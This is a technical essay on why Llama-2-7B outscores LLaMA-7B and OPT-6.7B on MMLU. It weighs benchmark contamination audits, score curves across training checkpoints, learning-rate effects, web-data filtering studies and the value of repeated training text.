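Leaving out the matched questions lowers Llama-2-7B's humanities score from 42.9% to 40.8%. The humanities make up about a third of MMLU, so the overall score falls by about 0.7 points.

The effect could be larger if matched questions in other subjects also helped. About 15.5% of all MMLU questions are not clean. If Llama-2-7B's advantage on them were as large in every subject as in the humanities, contamination would have added

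$$\frac{2{,}180}{14{,}042}\times(54.9-40.8)\approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

As a worst case, suppose the model would have scored only 25% on the matched questions if it had never seen them. Replacing 40.8 with 25 in the formula gives 4.6 points, still less than half the gain over LLaMA-7B.

The pattern across subjects also suggests that contamination had a small effect. Llama-2-7B scores 40.8% on clean humanities questions, 6.8 points above LLaMA-7B's score on all humanities questions. With no questions removed, the gap is 8.9 points. Llama-2-7B's biggest gains over LLaMA-7B were in the social sciences and in the group that is mainly business and health, where Touvron and colleagues report no effect of contamination.

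These calculations assume that contamination did not raise LLaMA-7B's score. If it did, the two models' gains would partly cancel out, and contamination would explain even less of the difference.

The audit can also miss some of the effect. It doesn't detect reworded or translated questions, and comparing clean and dirty questions within one model would not reveal a benefit that spreads to the clean ones. For example, a corpus with many practice exams could teach a model how lettered multiple-choice questions work, which would raise its score on all of MMLU.

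### Audits that include LLaMA-7B

Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, tested both models without access to their training data. They searched Bing for each question with its correct answer and checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the pages they found. A page counted as a match if it scored above 0.75 on a similarity measure that allows small changes in wording. They flagged 8.7% of MMLU using pages from 2017 to 2020 and 29.1% using pages from October 2020 to October 2023.

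| MMLU questions | LLaMA-7B | Llama-2-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match found | 34.3 | 43.1 | 8.8 |
| Matched without the answer | 33.7 | 34.3 | 0.6 |
| Matched with the answer | 32.2 | 45.8 | 13.6 |
| All questions | 33.6 | 43.4 | 9.8 |

Llama-2-7B leads by 8.8 points on questions with no match, about 90% of its lead on the full exam. The extra point on the full exam comes from the questions that were online with their answers. The overall scores fit the 29.1% share better than the 8.7% share, so the matched questions probably include some that went online after Meta collected LLaMA's data.

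Li and colleagues also report scores for the earlier search window, where Llama-2-7B leads by 6.6 points on unmatched questions and 7.3 on matched ones. The matched scores are all multiples of 1/123, which suggests that this comparison used only 123 matched questions.

The humanities results are harder to interpret. LLaMA-7B scored about the same on questions that were online with their answers (34.2%) as on unmatched ones (33.7%), while Llama-2-7B scored higher on the matched questions (55.6% against 41.9%). If the matched questions were simply easier, LLaMA-7B should have done better on them too. But LLaMA-13B, which was trained on the same number of tokens from the same mixture, scored 53.4% against 43.8%. LLaMA-7B may have been trained on the questions without learning enough from them, or may have handled the lettered format poorly.

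Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, had access to LLaMA's training corpus and concluded that earlier audits had underestimated the effect of contamination. They argued that adding up all the matched pieces of a question misses real contamination, and that it is better to measure only the longest matched run, as a share of the question. They estimated the performance gain as a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean questions. With this method, the gain on MMLU was statistically significant for all seven models they tested, including LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and was at least 10 points for LLaMA-65B.

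These gains may be overestimates. Singh and colleagues chose the cutoff between clean and contaminated questions that gave the strongest statistical signal for each model, which tends to favor large effects. For LLaMA-7B the cutoff was 8%, so a matched run of 8 tokens was enough to flag any question shorter than 100 tokens. The clean set would then contain disproportionately many long questions, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to contamination.

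Meta adopted 8-token matching for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that so many MMLU questions matched that it was impossible to get a good estimate of the gain, even with higher cutoffs.

### Tests on the model's outputs

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) looks for signs that a model was trained on a benchmark's files in their published order. A model that was not trained on a file should not systematically assign higher probability to its original order than to a random one. Oren and colleagues split a file into 50 parts, computed the probability the model gives to each part in its original order, and subtracted the average for shuffled versions of that part. If the differences are reliably above zero, the model was probably trained on the file.

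The method was checked on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on text that included copies of known test sets. It detected every test set that appeared at least 10 times but none of the three that appeared only once.

Some of MMLU's 57 subject files seem to have an order that any model would rate as more likely. Oren and colleagues therefore dropped 14 files that the test flagged for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical papers. On the other 43, the combined p-value was 0.014 for Llama-2-7B and 0.362 for Pythia-1.4B, which they interpret as a sign of mild contamination in Llama-2-7B. This isn't proof, because choosing which files to drop weakens the statistical guarantee. The test also misses questions that appeared in the training data on ordinary web pages in a different order.

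Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, used GPT-4 Turbo to reword benchmark questions and write similar new ones, then tested 20 well-known models on these and the originals. For each model, they used the other models' scores to estimate how well it should do on the original questions, given its score on the reworded or new ones. A model that does much better on the originals than this estimate has an inflated score.

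None of the 20 models did significantly worse on reworded questions than expected. On newly written questions, five results still showed significant inflation, estimated at about 3 to 8 points, after Dekoninck and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. None of the five involved MMLU or a 7B Llama model. These estimates compare each model with the others, whose scores may also be inflated.

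### Rewriting the questions or retraining the model

*MMLU-CF* (2024) introduces a replacement exam with 10,000 test questions, rewritten under three rules meant to prevent recall from training data. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.5% on it, and another model that had scored 88.0% on MMLU scored far lower on the new exam. We can't tell from these results how much contamination raised the original scores, because the new questions may also be harder. ConStat avoids this problem by using other models' scores to adjust for difficulty.

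A 2026 audit, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions online. It estimated that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject category. Six recent models scored an average of 7.0 points lower when 100 of the questions were reworded to refer to their subject indirectly. The drop could be due to the new wording being harder to understand, as well as to models no longer recalling memorized answers. The audit did not include OPT, LLaMA-7B or Llama-2-7B.

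The most direct test is to remove the questions and train the model again. *DataComp-LM* (2024) searched DCLM-baseline for pages containing an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, and deleted the matching text. A 7B model trained on about 280 billion tokens of the remaining text scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 51.8% for the same model trained on the original text. The paper did not measure how much scores vary between identical runs, so the 0.9-point rise may be noise. DCLM-baseline had the highest MMLU dirty rate of the corpora that Xu and colleagues searched, so a corpus can have a high match rate with little or no effect on the score.

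Other controlled experiments found small effects. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025), removing documents that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark slightly lowered English scores. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) added test questions to the training data of small models. When the token budget grew with model size, as is standard, including a question once raised accuracy on such questions by up to 3 points. If that held for the 15.5% of MMLU questions that were not clean in Llama 2's audit, it would add less than half a point to the overall score. The effect grew with repetition, and four copies gave a 124-million-parameter model trained on 7 billion tokens a 5-point advantage on the questions it had seen.

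## Scores followed through a single training run

Finished models differ in more than token count. They may also differ in corpus, design or the share of benchmark questions that leaked into the training data. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run removes most of these differences. If a developer saves a copy of a model after 250 billion tokens and another after 500 billion, both copies have the same architecture, code and tokenizer. If the training program shuffles its corpus, both were also trained on the same mixture of text. Scoring them with the same test program shows what the second 250 billion tokens added.

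*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known collection of checkpoints. It trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each, in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints per model. The models scored about the same as OPT models of equal size on common benchmarks, which supports using Pythia-6.9B as a substitute for OPT-6.7B. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose during training mainly in the larger models. After about 136 billion tokens, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters also began to do better on questions whose subjects appeared more often in the training data. Smaller models mostly did not, so extra tokens seem to add facts only if the model is large enough to store them. Pythia's letter-scored MMLU curve is not very informative, since even the 6.9B model finished near 25%, the score expected from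 guessing.

### The learning rate at a checkpoint

A checkpoint is not quite the model that a shorter run would have produced. Training programs make large adjustments for most of a run and shrink them toward the end. While the adjustments are large, each batch of text pushes the parameters in a slightly different direction, and they keep overshooting settings that would give a lower loss. Smaller adjustments let them settle. Leaving out the short warm-up, Meta's schedule for LLaMA and Llama 2 was

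$$\eta(p) = \eta_{\text{peak}}\left(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \frac{1+\cos \pi p}{2}\right)$$

where η is the learning rate and p is the fraction of the run completed. LLaMA-7B finished its 1 trillion tokens at 10% of the peak rate. Llama-2-7B had the same peak and twice the budget, so it was still at 55% when it passed 1 trillion. A copy saved at that moment would probably have scored lower than a model that Meta had planned to stop there, even with identical text. A curve drawn through checkpoints therefore understates the middle of a run and exaggerates what the last tokens contributed.

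Training a separate model to completion for each token budget is cleaner than comparing checkpoints from a single run, but it is expensive. Allen-Zhu (2025) estimates in *Physics of Language Models* that training one 8B model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 40,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $100,000. Saving checkpoints from a run that a developer is already doing adds almost no cost.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, held the learning rate constant for 500 billion tokens, then lowered it tenfold over another 100 billion. During that last stage, the MMLU score of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 36.2% to 40.5%, a bigger gain than the 2.6 points from the previous 125 billion tokens. But they switched to text with much more reasoning in it at the same time, which makes the effect of the learning rate hard to isolate. The model's HellaSwag score fell slightly,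 from 62.9% to 62.1%, and its TriviaQA score barely changed, while its results on maths problems improved sharply. They tested MMLU by having the model reason in writing before it answered, so the new text probably explains much of the MMLU gain.

### Falling loss and rising scores

Meta's LLaMA paper includes curves of this kind for all four model sizes, tested during training on several question-answering and common-sense benchmarks. Most scores rose steadily as the training loss fell. Scores on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, varied so much that Touvron and colleagues suspected the benchmark was unreliable. Scores on WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, followed the loss less closely, and the 33B and 65B models scored about the same on it throughout training. The curves do not cover MMLU, so they can't show when LLaMA-7B's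 score rose above chance.

Touvron and colleagues published Llama 2's training loss, which showed no sign of saturation after 2 trillion tokens. The loss curve is weak evidence about benchmark scores. The falling learning rate lowers the loss near the end of a run even if the model learns little from the new text, and a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score.

*Baichuan 2* (2023), from the Chinese company Baichuan, reports that its 7B model improved consistently across checkpoints from 220 billion to 2.64 trillion tokens, with "ample room" for further gains at the end. *LLM360* (2023) describes Amber, an open 7B model with 360 checkpoints. Amber's HellaSwag and ARC scores rose throughout training, but its TruthfulQA score seemed to fall. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and a model that has learned to imitate web text better may repeat them more often.

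### When MMLU leaves chance level

MMLU behaves differently from these benchmarks, because a model's score can stay near 25% for hundreds of billions of tokens. OpenLM-7B is a useful example because it is so close to LLaMA-7B. LAION's *Introducing OpenLM* (2023), a post from a non-profit research group, describes a model with LLaMA's architecture apart from its tokenizer and normalization. Nearly three-quarters of its training text came from RedPajama, the public imitation of LLaMA's corpus. LAION tested it without solved examples at six points:

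| Tokens (billions) | 275 | 500 | 675 | 775 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no examples (%) | 25 | 25 | 27 | 27 | 28 | 30 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 64 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 69 | 70 |

After training on 1.25 trillion tokens, 78% of its planned run, OpenLM-7B scored 34% with five examples in the prompt. This matched LLaMA-7B's score on the same evaluation program. LAION does not give its learning-rate schedule, but on Meta's schedule the rate would still have been about 20% of its peak at that point, so a run planned to end there might have scored slightly higher.

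The MMLU score of LAION's 1-billion-parameter model stayed at chance level, between 23% and 26%, over 1.6 trillion tokens of training. The model was clearly still learning from the text, because its HellaSwag score rose from 50% to 61% over the same period.

*The Fine Line* (2024) includes a run of 1.3 trillion tokens with a much sharper change in scores, shown in the table below. The caption identifies the model as Amber-7B, but *LLM360* reports 30.8% on MMLU for the finished Amber, about 11 points below the last MMLU score in the table. Either the label is wrong or the two groups tested the model very differently. ARC-Easy is the easier companion to ARC-Challenge.

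| Tokens (billions) | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 24.9 | 26.8 | 61.2 |
| 201 | 25.7 | 30.0 | 63.9 |
| 302 | 28.4 | 27.2 | 65.6 |
| 398 | 25.7 | 23.3 | 66.0 |
| 499 | 24.8 | 24.2 | 67.5 |
| 600 | 25.2 | 28.8 | 68.2 |
| 700 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 68.9 |
| 801 | 29.5 | 28.8 | 69.3 |
| 902 | 30.6 | 27.7 | 70.3 |
| 998 | 35.3 | 33.5 | 70.2 |
| 1,099 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 70.9 |
| 1,200 | 41.3 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
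| 1,300 | 42.0 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

MMLU stayed near chance for about 700 billion tokens and then gained almost 15 points in the next 600 billion. ARC-Easy, which also has about four options per question, stayed near 25% even longer and then rose about 20 points. OpenLM-7B scored 60% on ARC-Easy after 275 billion tokens, so a score of 25% on such easy questions almost certainly comes from scoring the model on answer letters. HellaSwag rose smoothly the whole time. Faster learning of facts might have raised MMLU alone, so the jumps on both lettered exams, with none on HellaSwag, suggest that the model learned to match answers to their letters.

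The runs by Wu and colleagues show a similar jump on CommonsenseQA, where guessing scores about 20%. Their 4B model scored 20.4%, 28.3%, 47.9% and 52.9% after 125, 250, 375 and 500 billion tokens. Their 1B model scored about 20% at every checkpoint, while their largest model reached 54.2% after 250 billion tokens. Larger models trained on the same text seem to learn the format sooner.

The April 2024 OLMo-7B discussed earlier needed about 400 billion tokens to rise above chance. *Chinese Tiny LLM* (2024) tracks CT-LLM, a small model trained mainly on Chinese text. Its MMLU score was 26.7% after 307 billion tokens, 27.8% after 400 billion and 37.1% at the end of training. Its score on CMMLU, a similar Chinese exam, also rose above chance between 300 and 400 billion tokens. The 7B models here were all near chance at 300 billion tokens, which supports the earlier suggestion that OPT-6.7B stopped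 training too soon to learn the format.

LLaMA-7B's training may have ended while its score was still rising. It scored 35.1% after 1 trillion tokens, almost the same as the run in *The Fine Line* after 998 billion, and that run gained another 6 points over the next 200 billion. Training LLaMA-7B to 2 trillion tokens without changing its data mix could have produced much of Llama-2-7B's ten-point gain. The OpenLM-7B results suggest a slower rise, though, so the gain would depend on details of the text and training recipe that nobody has isolated.

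### Noise between checkpoints

MMLU scores also go up and down between checkpoints, by 2 to 3 points in the 64 models that Allen-Zhu trained. Each model had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of web text that Nvidia had filtered and partly rewritten with a language model. On ARC-Challenge, Allen-Zhu had to average five checkpoints at a time to separate the score curves of two model designs.

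CT-LLM's score fluctuated even more. It fell from 33.5% after 707 billion tokens to 30.6% after 800 billion, rose to 35.4% after 907 billion, and fell to 33.8% after 1 trillion. Someone who had only the first two of these checkpoints would conclude that training was making the model worse.

The sampling error calculated earlier, about 0.4 points, does not explain these swings. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so a change in the score means that the model's answers changed. These changes probably occur because a model that gives several answers similar probabilities chooses partly from a bias toward certain letters, and further training can shift that bias from A to C without changing the model's knowledge of the subject. A finished model's published score therefore depends partly on when its training stopped.

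Allen-Zhu avoided relying on the last checkpoint by comparing whole curves. The aim was to test Canon layers, a small addition to a transformer that mixes each position's numbers with those of the three positions before it:

$$y_t = x_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot x_{t-k}$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of numbers at position t before the layer, and $y_t$ is the list after it. The index k counts positions back from t, and each $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. Suppose a text contains "A B" and "A" appears again later. To predict "B", the model can first record at the position of "B" that "A" came just before it, then later look for a position with that record. A Canon layer directly supplies the first step, which ordinary attention has to learn. The layers add at most 0.15% to the number of parameters.

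For each model size, Allen-Zhu found how many tokens $t_C$ the model with Canon layers needed to match the final MMLU score of the plain model after T tokens:

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{t_C}{T}$$

At 8B, the new model needed about 720 billion tokens to match the plain model's score after 1 trillion, a saving of 27.7%. The savings at 1 trillion tokens were 32.0% for the 3B model and 25.5% for the 1.3B model. Because scores fluctuate, an unusually high score at one checkpoint can make the saving look too large, but smoothing the 8B curve gave a similar saving of 25.5% to 28.1%. Moving the target score by one point in either direction gave 26.5% to 33.9%. The new recipe also changed how the model encodes positions, so the saving is the combined effect of both changes.

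A 27.7% token saving is equivalent to training the plain model on 1.38 times as many tokens, or a little under half a doubling. Adding a few simple weights to each layer can therefore shift an MMLU curve by as much as several hundred billion tokens. This matters when comparing OPT-6.7B with LLaMA-7B, because they differ in design as well as in token count.

### Points per doubling within one run

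The earlier comparison of finished models gave about 6 points per doubling of pretraining tokens from OPT-6.7B to LLaMA-7B and 10 from LLaMA-7B to Llama-2-7B. The table applies the same calculation to two checkpoints from a single run, except in the last row, which compares two complete runs by Allen-Zhu. The 20B model from Wu and colleagues is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 1 billion of its 20 billion parameters.

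| Model | Stretch of training (billion tokens) | MMLU at start and end | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLM-7B | 275 to 500 | 25 to 25 | 0 |
| OpenLM-7B | 500 to 1,000 | 25 to 28 | 3 |
| Run labelled Amber-7B | 101 to 398 | 24.9 to 25.7 | 0.4 |
| Run labelled Amber-7B | 600 to 1,200 | 25.2 to 41.3 | 16.1 |
| CT-LLM | 93 to 307 | 27.1 to 26.7 | −0.3 |
| CT-LLM | 307 to 600 | 26.7 to 32.2 | 5.7 |
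| CT-LLM | 600 to 1,107 | 32.2 to 35.6 | 3.9 |
| 20B mixture of experts | 125 to 250 | 29.8 to 35.1 | 5.3 |
| 20B mixture of experts | 250 to 500 | 35.1 to 41.5 | 6.4 |
| Plain 1.3B model | 1,000 to 2,000 (separate runs) | 44.5 to 45.5 | 1.0 |

The gain from doubling the number of training tokens changes over the course of a run. In the three runs that started at chance level, the gain per doubling was close to zero for the first few hundred billion tokens and then rose, reaching 16 points in one case. An average gain per doubling would be too high for the flat part of these runs and too low for the steep part.

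Scores in the mixture-of-experts run rose more evenly. Wu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant throughout this stage, so a falling rate can't have exaggerated the later gains. Their other four models also gained more between 250 and 500 billion tokens than between 125 and 250 billion. The 4B model gained 6.3 points in the later interval and 4.2 in the earlier one, and the 1B model gained 3.2 and 2.5. These tests require written reasoning, so the scores are not directly comparable with LLaMA-7B's or Llama-2-7B's.

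There is some evidence that the gain shrinks once a model is well above chance. CT-LLM gained less per doubling after 600 billion tokens than just before, but its scores swung by several points between checkpoints, so the difference is uncertain. The two complete 1.3B runs, of 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, give better evidence because the learning rate had fallen to 1% of its peak by the end of both. Doubling the tokens added one point on MMLU and left the average over 13 benchmarks unchanged at 57.7%. With Canon layers, MMLU fell from 47.0% to 46.8%. The 1-trillion and 2-trillion runs used different batch sizes and learning rates, so Allen-Zhu treats the comparison as illustrative only.

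The 8B curves give a rough estimate of the gain per doubling of tokens for a model closer in size to Llama-2-7B. The version with Canon layers matched the plain model's final score of 60.6% for the first time after about 720 billion tokens, and finished at 62.4% after 1 trillion. It gained 1.8 points in a little under half a doubling, or about 4 points per doubling. The falling learning rate probably accounts for part of that gain.

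## Experiments that hold tokens fixed and change the data or the design

In a 2024 project, researchers kept the model, the training program and the token budget the same and changed only the text, so any difference between runs came from the text, apart from random variation. One model from the project, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored 50.8% on MMLU after training on 276 billion tokens of filtered web pages. OPT-6.7B processed slightly more tokens and scored at chance level. Llama-2-7B processed seven times as many tokens as the 2024 model and scored five points lower than it.

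We can express these results in tokens by asking how many each model needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{token ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens needed with the ordinary text or design}}{\text{tokens needed with the better one}}$$

If a model needs 2 trillion tokens of one corpus to score 45% but only 500 billion of another, the token ratio is 4. By the same measure, Allen-Zhu's Canon layers have a ratio of about 1.4.

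### One training recipe and many corpora

*DataComp-LM* is a testbed for comparing corpora. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens from all the Common Crawl data collected before 2023. Researchers select data from the pool and train at one of five scales, from a 412-million-parameter model on 8.2 billion tokens to a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 276 billion. The small scales are useful because corpora rank in much the same order at every size. The correlation between scores at the smallest scale and at 7B was 0.885.

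The project's own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, came out of four steps:

1. The team extracted the text again from the original web pages. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text, but it contains more menus and page clutter, and small models trained on it scored about 3.4 points lower on a set of 22 benchmarks.
2. They applied rules from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb. These keep English pages and drop blocked addresses, pages of unsuitable length and repetitive text.
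3. They removed near-duplicates.
4. They scored every remaining page with a small classifier and kept the top 10%.

The classifier looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages. The good examples were instructions with responses from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The four steps left 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

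The choice of good examples for the filter had a large effect on scores. With Wikipedia pages as the good examples instead, a 7B model trained on 138 billion tokens scored 35.7 on CORE, compared with 41.0. CORE combines the 22 benchmarks and is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. Meta's filter for LLaMA similarly used the pages that Wikipedia cites as its good examples. Among 7B models trained on 276 billion tokens, changing only the filter produced MMLU scores from 35% to 44%.

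DataComp-LM also tested LLaMA's recipe of mixing web pages with books, code, Wikipedia, arXiv papers and Stack Exchange. Giving the non-web sources a third of the tokens raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's CORE score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4 and by 1.4 when it was RefinedWeb. The same mixture lowered the score by 1.6 points when the web text was an early version of DCLM-Baseline. The non-web sources seem to make up for weak filtering of the web pages, and to become less useful when the filtering is good.

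The table shows the 7B results next to those of two Meta models that the team scored in the same way. EXTENDED is like CORE but covers all 53 of the project's benchmarks.

| Model or corpus | Tokens (trillions) | MMLU | CORE | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 7B | 0.14 | 26.3 | 38.7 | 22.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 7B | 0.28 | 37.3 | 41.9 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline, 7B | 0.14 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 25.0 |
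| DCLM-Baseline, 7B | 0.28 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 31.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline, 7B | 2.6 | 63.7 | 57.1 | 45.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.0 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0 | 66.2 | 57.6 | 46.3 |

Models trained on 0.28 trillion tokens from two different filtered web corpora scored 13.5 points apart. This difference is larger than the gap between LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, and neither token count nor design explains any of it. With both corpora, scores also rose steeply early on, as they do in single training runs. DCLM-Baseline gained 12.5 points when the tokens doubled from 138 to 276 billion, and about 4 points per doubling after that.

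The 2.6-trillion-token model came within 2.5 points of Llama 3 8B, which processed 5.8 times as many tokens. Llama 3 8B is also slightly larger, so it used 6.6 times as much training compute. The long run tested more than the filter, because the team also added code and mathematical text and raised the share of maths to 30% near the end.

DCLM-Baseline also contains much duplicate text. Removing exact duplicates across the whole corpus left about 2 trillion tokens, and removing near-duplicates left about 1 trillion. The 2.6-trillion-token model was therefore probably trained on more than one copy of much of its text.

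### Grading pages for educational value

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built FineWeb-Edu with a different kind of classifier. They started with FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus of cleaned web pages. Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 of those pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points for each criterion a page met. The prompt focused on school-level knowledge, because otherwise the model tended to give higher grades to technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

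Grading all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller model to predict the grades. They trained it on 410,000 of the graded pages and held back 50,000 to check it. They then rounded its predictions to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

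In one comparison, each model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens from a single corpus. The MMLU score rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu, and the score on ARC's school science questions rose from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on the web portion of Matrix, the next best corpus on MMLU, needed about 300 billion tokens, about eight times as many, to reach a similar score.

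These scores look surprisingly high for such small models. In *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) tested the same FineWeb-Edu model with five solved examples, and it scored 25%, which is chance level. Penedo and colleagues almost certainly scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, which small models handle far better. Their eightfold ratio therefore measures how quickly a model learns to recognise right answers, and is only weak evidence of when it learns to answer with letters.

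### Three corpora at a trillion tokens

Nezhurina and colleagues trained one design in four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on eight corpora. Most runs used 50 or 300 billion tokens. They extended the 1.7-billion-parameter runs on the three best corpora to 1 trillion, which matches LLaMA-7B's token budget:

| Corpus | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average of 11 tests |
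|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 50 | 62 | 72 | 80 | 66 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 24 | 19 | 70 | 76 | 57 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 26 | 20 | 67 | 76 | 56 |

Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-HQ combines real web pages with text that a language model wrote or rephrased, much of it as instructions and answers. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that this text teaches a model how multiple-choice questions work. The scores support this explanation, because Nemotron's lead over DCLM-Baseline shrinks from 9 points across all eleven tests to fewer than 3 without MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the two tests on which models trained on the other corpora score at chance.

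Nezhurina and colleagues also suggest that base models learn the format only if their corpus includes instruction-like samples, but this claim is probably too strong. Their comparison includes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that scored 47% after 4 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and the 7B model in *DataComp-LM* scored 38.3% after 138 billion tokens. Models can also learn the format if they are larger or train longer, and instruction-like text seems to help them learn it much sooner.

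The Nemotron model processed 1 trillion tokens and matched the MMLU score of SmolLM2-1.7B, which processed 11 trillion. This is the largest token ratio in these studies, but if most of the difference comes from learning the format, we can infer little from it about how much knowledge the extra 10 trillion tokens added.

### LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B against the Comma models

The closest match to the comparison between LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B comes from Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*. To test whether text in the public domain or under open licences is enough to train a good model, they trained two 7B models called Comma on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, the same token counts as the two Llama models. Comma's design and training settings closely follow Llama's.

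English web pages made up about 82% of LLaMA's training tokens, but openly licensed web pages made up 9% of Comma's. Research papers supplied about 34% of Comma's tokens, Stack Exchange 13% and code 13%. To choose Comma's shares, Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source by itself and gave more weight to the sources that produced better scores.

The table compares all four models on the same tests. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. HumanEval is the coding test.

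| Test | LLaMA-7B, 1T | Comma, 1T | Llama-2-7B, 2T | Comma, 2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8 | 59.4 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 72.5 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 19.9 | 36.5 | 26.1 | 44.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | 53.4 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.4 |

With 1 trillion tokens each, Comma scored 7.6 points higher than LLaMA-7B on MMLU and 13.6 points lower on HellaSwag. Changing the text therefore moved MMLU about three-quarters as much as Meta's step from LLaMA-7B to Llama-2-7B, with no extra tokens. The training recipe also affected the score. Kandpal and colleagues averaged ten late checkpoints to make the final model, which scored 40.2% on MMLU without averaging. Two more runs, with a larger batch size or a different order of text, scored 42.9% and 41.4%, so a gap of a point or two between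 recipes is normal.

The Comma models also give the best available estimate of how much Llama-2-7B gained from its second trillion tokens. Doubling the training tokens on the same mixture raised Comma's MMLU score by 7.4 points, while Llama-2-7B scored 11.0 points higher than LLaMA-7B on this evaluation. If Meta's models behaved like Comma, about two-thirds of their gap came from the additional tokens and the rest from the new data mixture. But Comma scored 42% before the doubling and LLaMA-7B scored only 35%, so LLaMA-7B may have been at a stage where scores rise faster with more tokens. The longer Comma run also used a larger batch and a higher learning rate, and its second trillion tokens were nearly all repeats.

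### What repeated text is worth

Kandpal and colleagues list how many times each source was used to train the 1-trillion-token Comma model. Most of the better sources were used six times, but only a quarter of the patent text was used. These counts imply that the model was trained on only about 315 billion unique tokens, a third as many as LLaMA-7B. The 2-trillion-token model was trained on the same mixture twice, so some sources were repeated up to 16 times.

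Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much this kind of repetition degrades a model. They trained about 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters for up to 900 billion tokens, using subsets of C4. In the most useful comparison, they trained one 8.7B model for a single pass over 178 billion tokens and another for four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss on new text was only 0.5% higher, and up to four passes made no difference to its benchmark results.

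They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect as a repeated corpus:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. While R is small, each repeat is worth almost as much as new text. As R grows, D', the equivalent amount of new text, approaches about 16U, so repeating a corpus can't make it worth more than about 16 times its size.

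For OPT-6.7B, U is 180 billion and R is 0.67, since the model made 1.67 passes on average:

$$D' = 180 + 180 \times 15 \times \left(1 - e^{-0.67/15}\right) \approx 297 \text{ billion}$$

By this estimate, the 120 billion repeated tokens helped OPT about as much as 117 billion new ones would have, so repetition explains almost none of OPT-6.7B's low score. Xia and colleagues had reason to flag the repetition, but OPT's full budget of 300 billion tokens is the right figure to use when comparing it with other models.

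Applying the formula to each of Comma's sources separately gives the equivalent of about 900 billion fresh tokens for the 1-trillion-token model and 1.6 trillion for the 2-trillion-token model. The second trillion tokens were therefore equivalent to roughly 700 billion fresh ones, so Comma's 7.4-point gain probably understates the gain from doubling the token count with fresh text. However, the formula predicts loss on ordinary web text and has not been fitted to MMLU scores.

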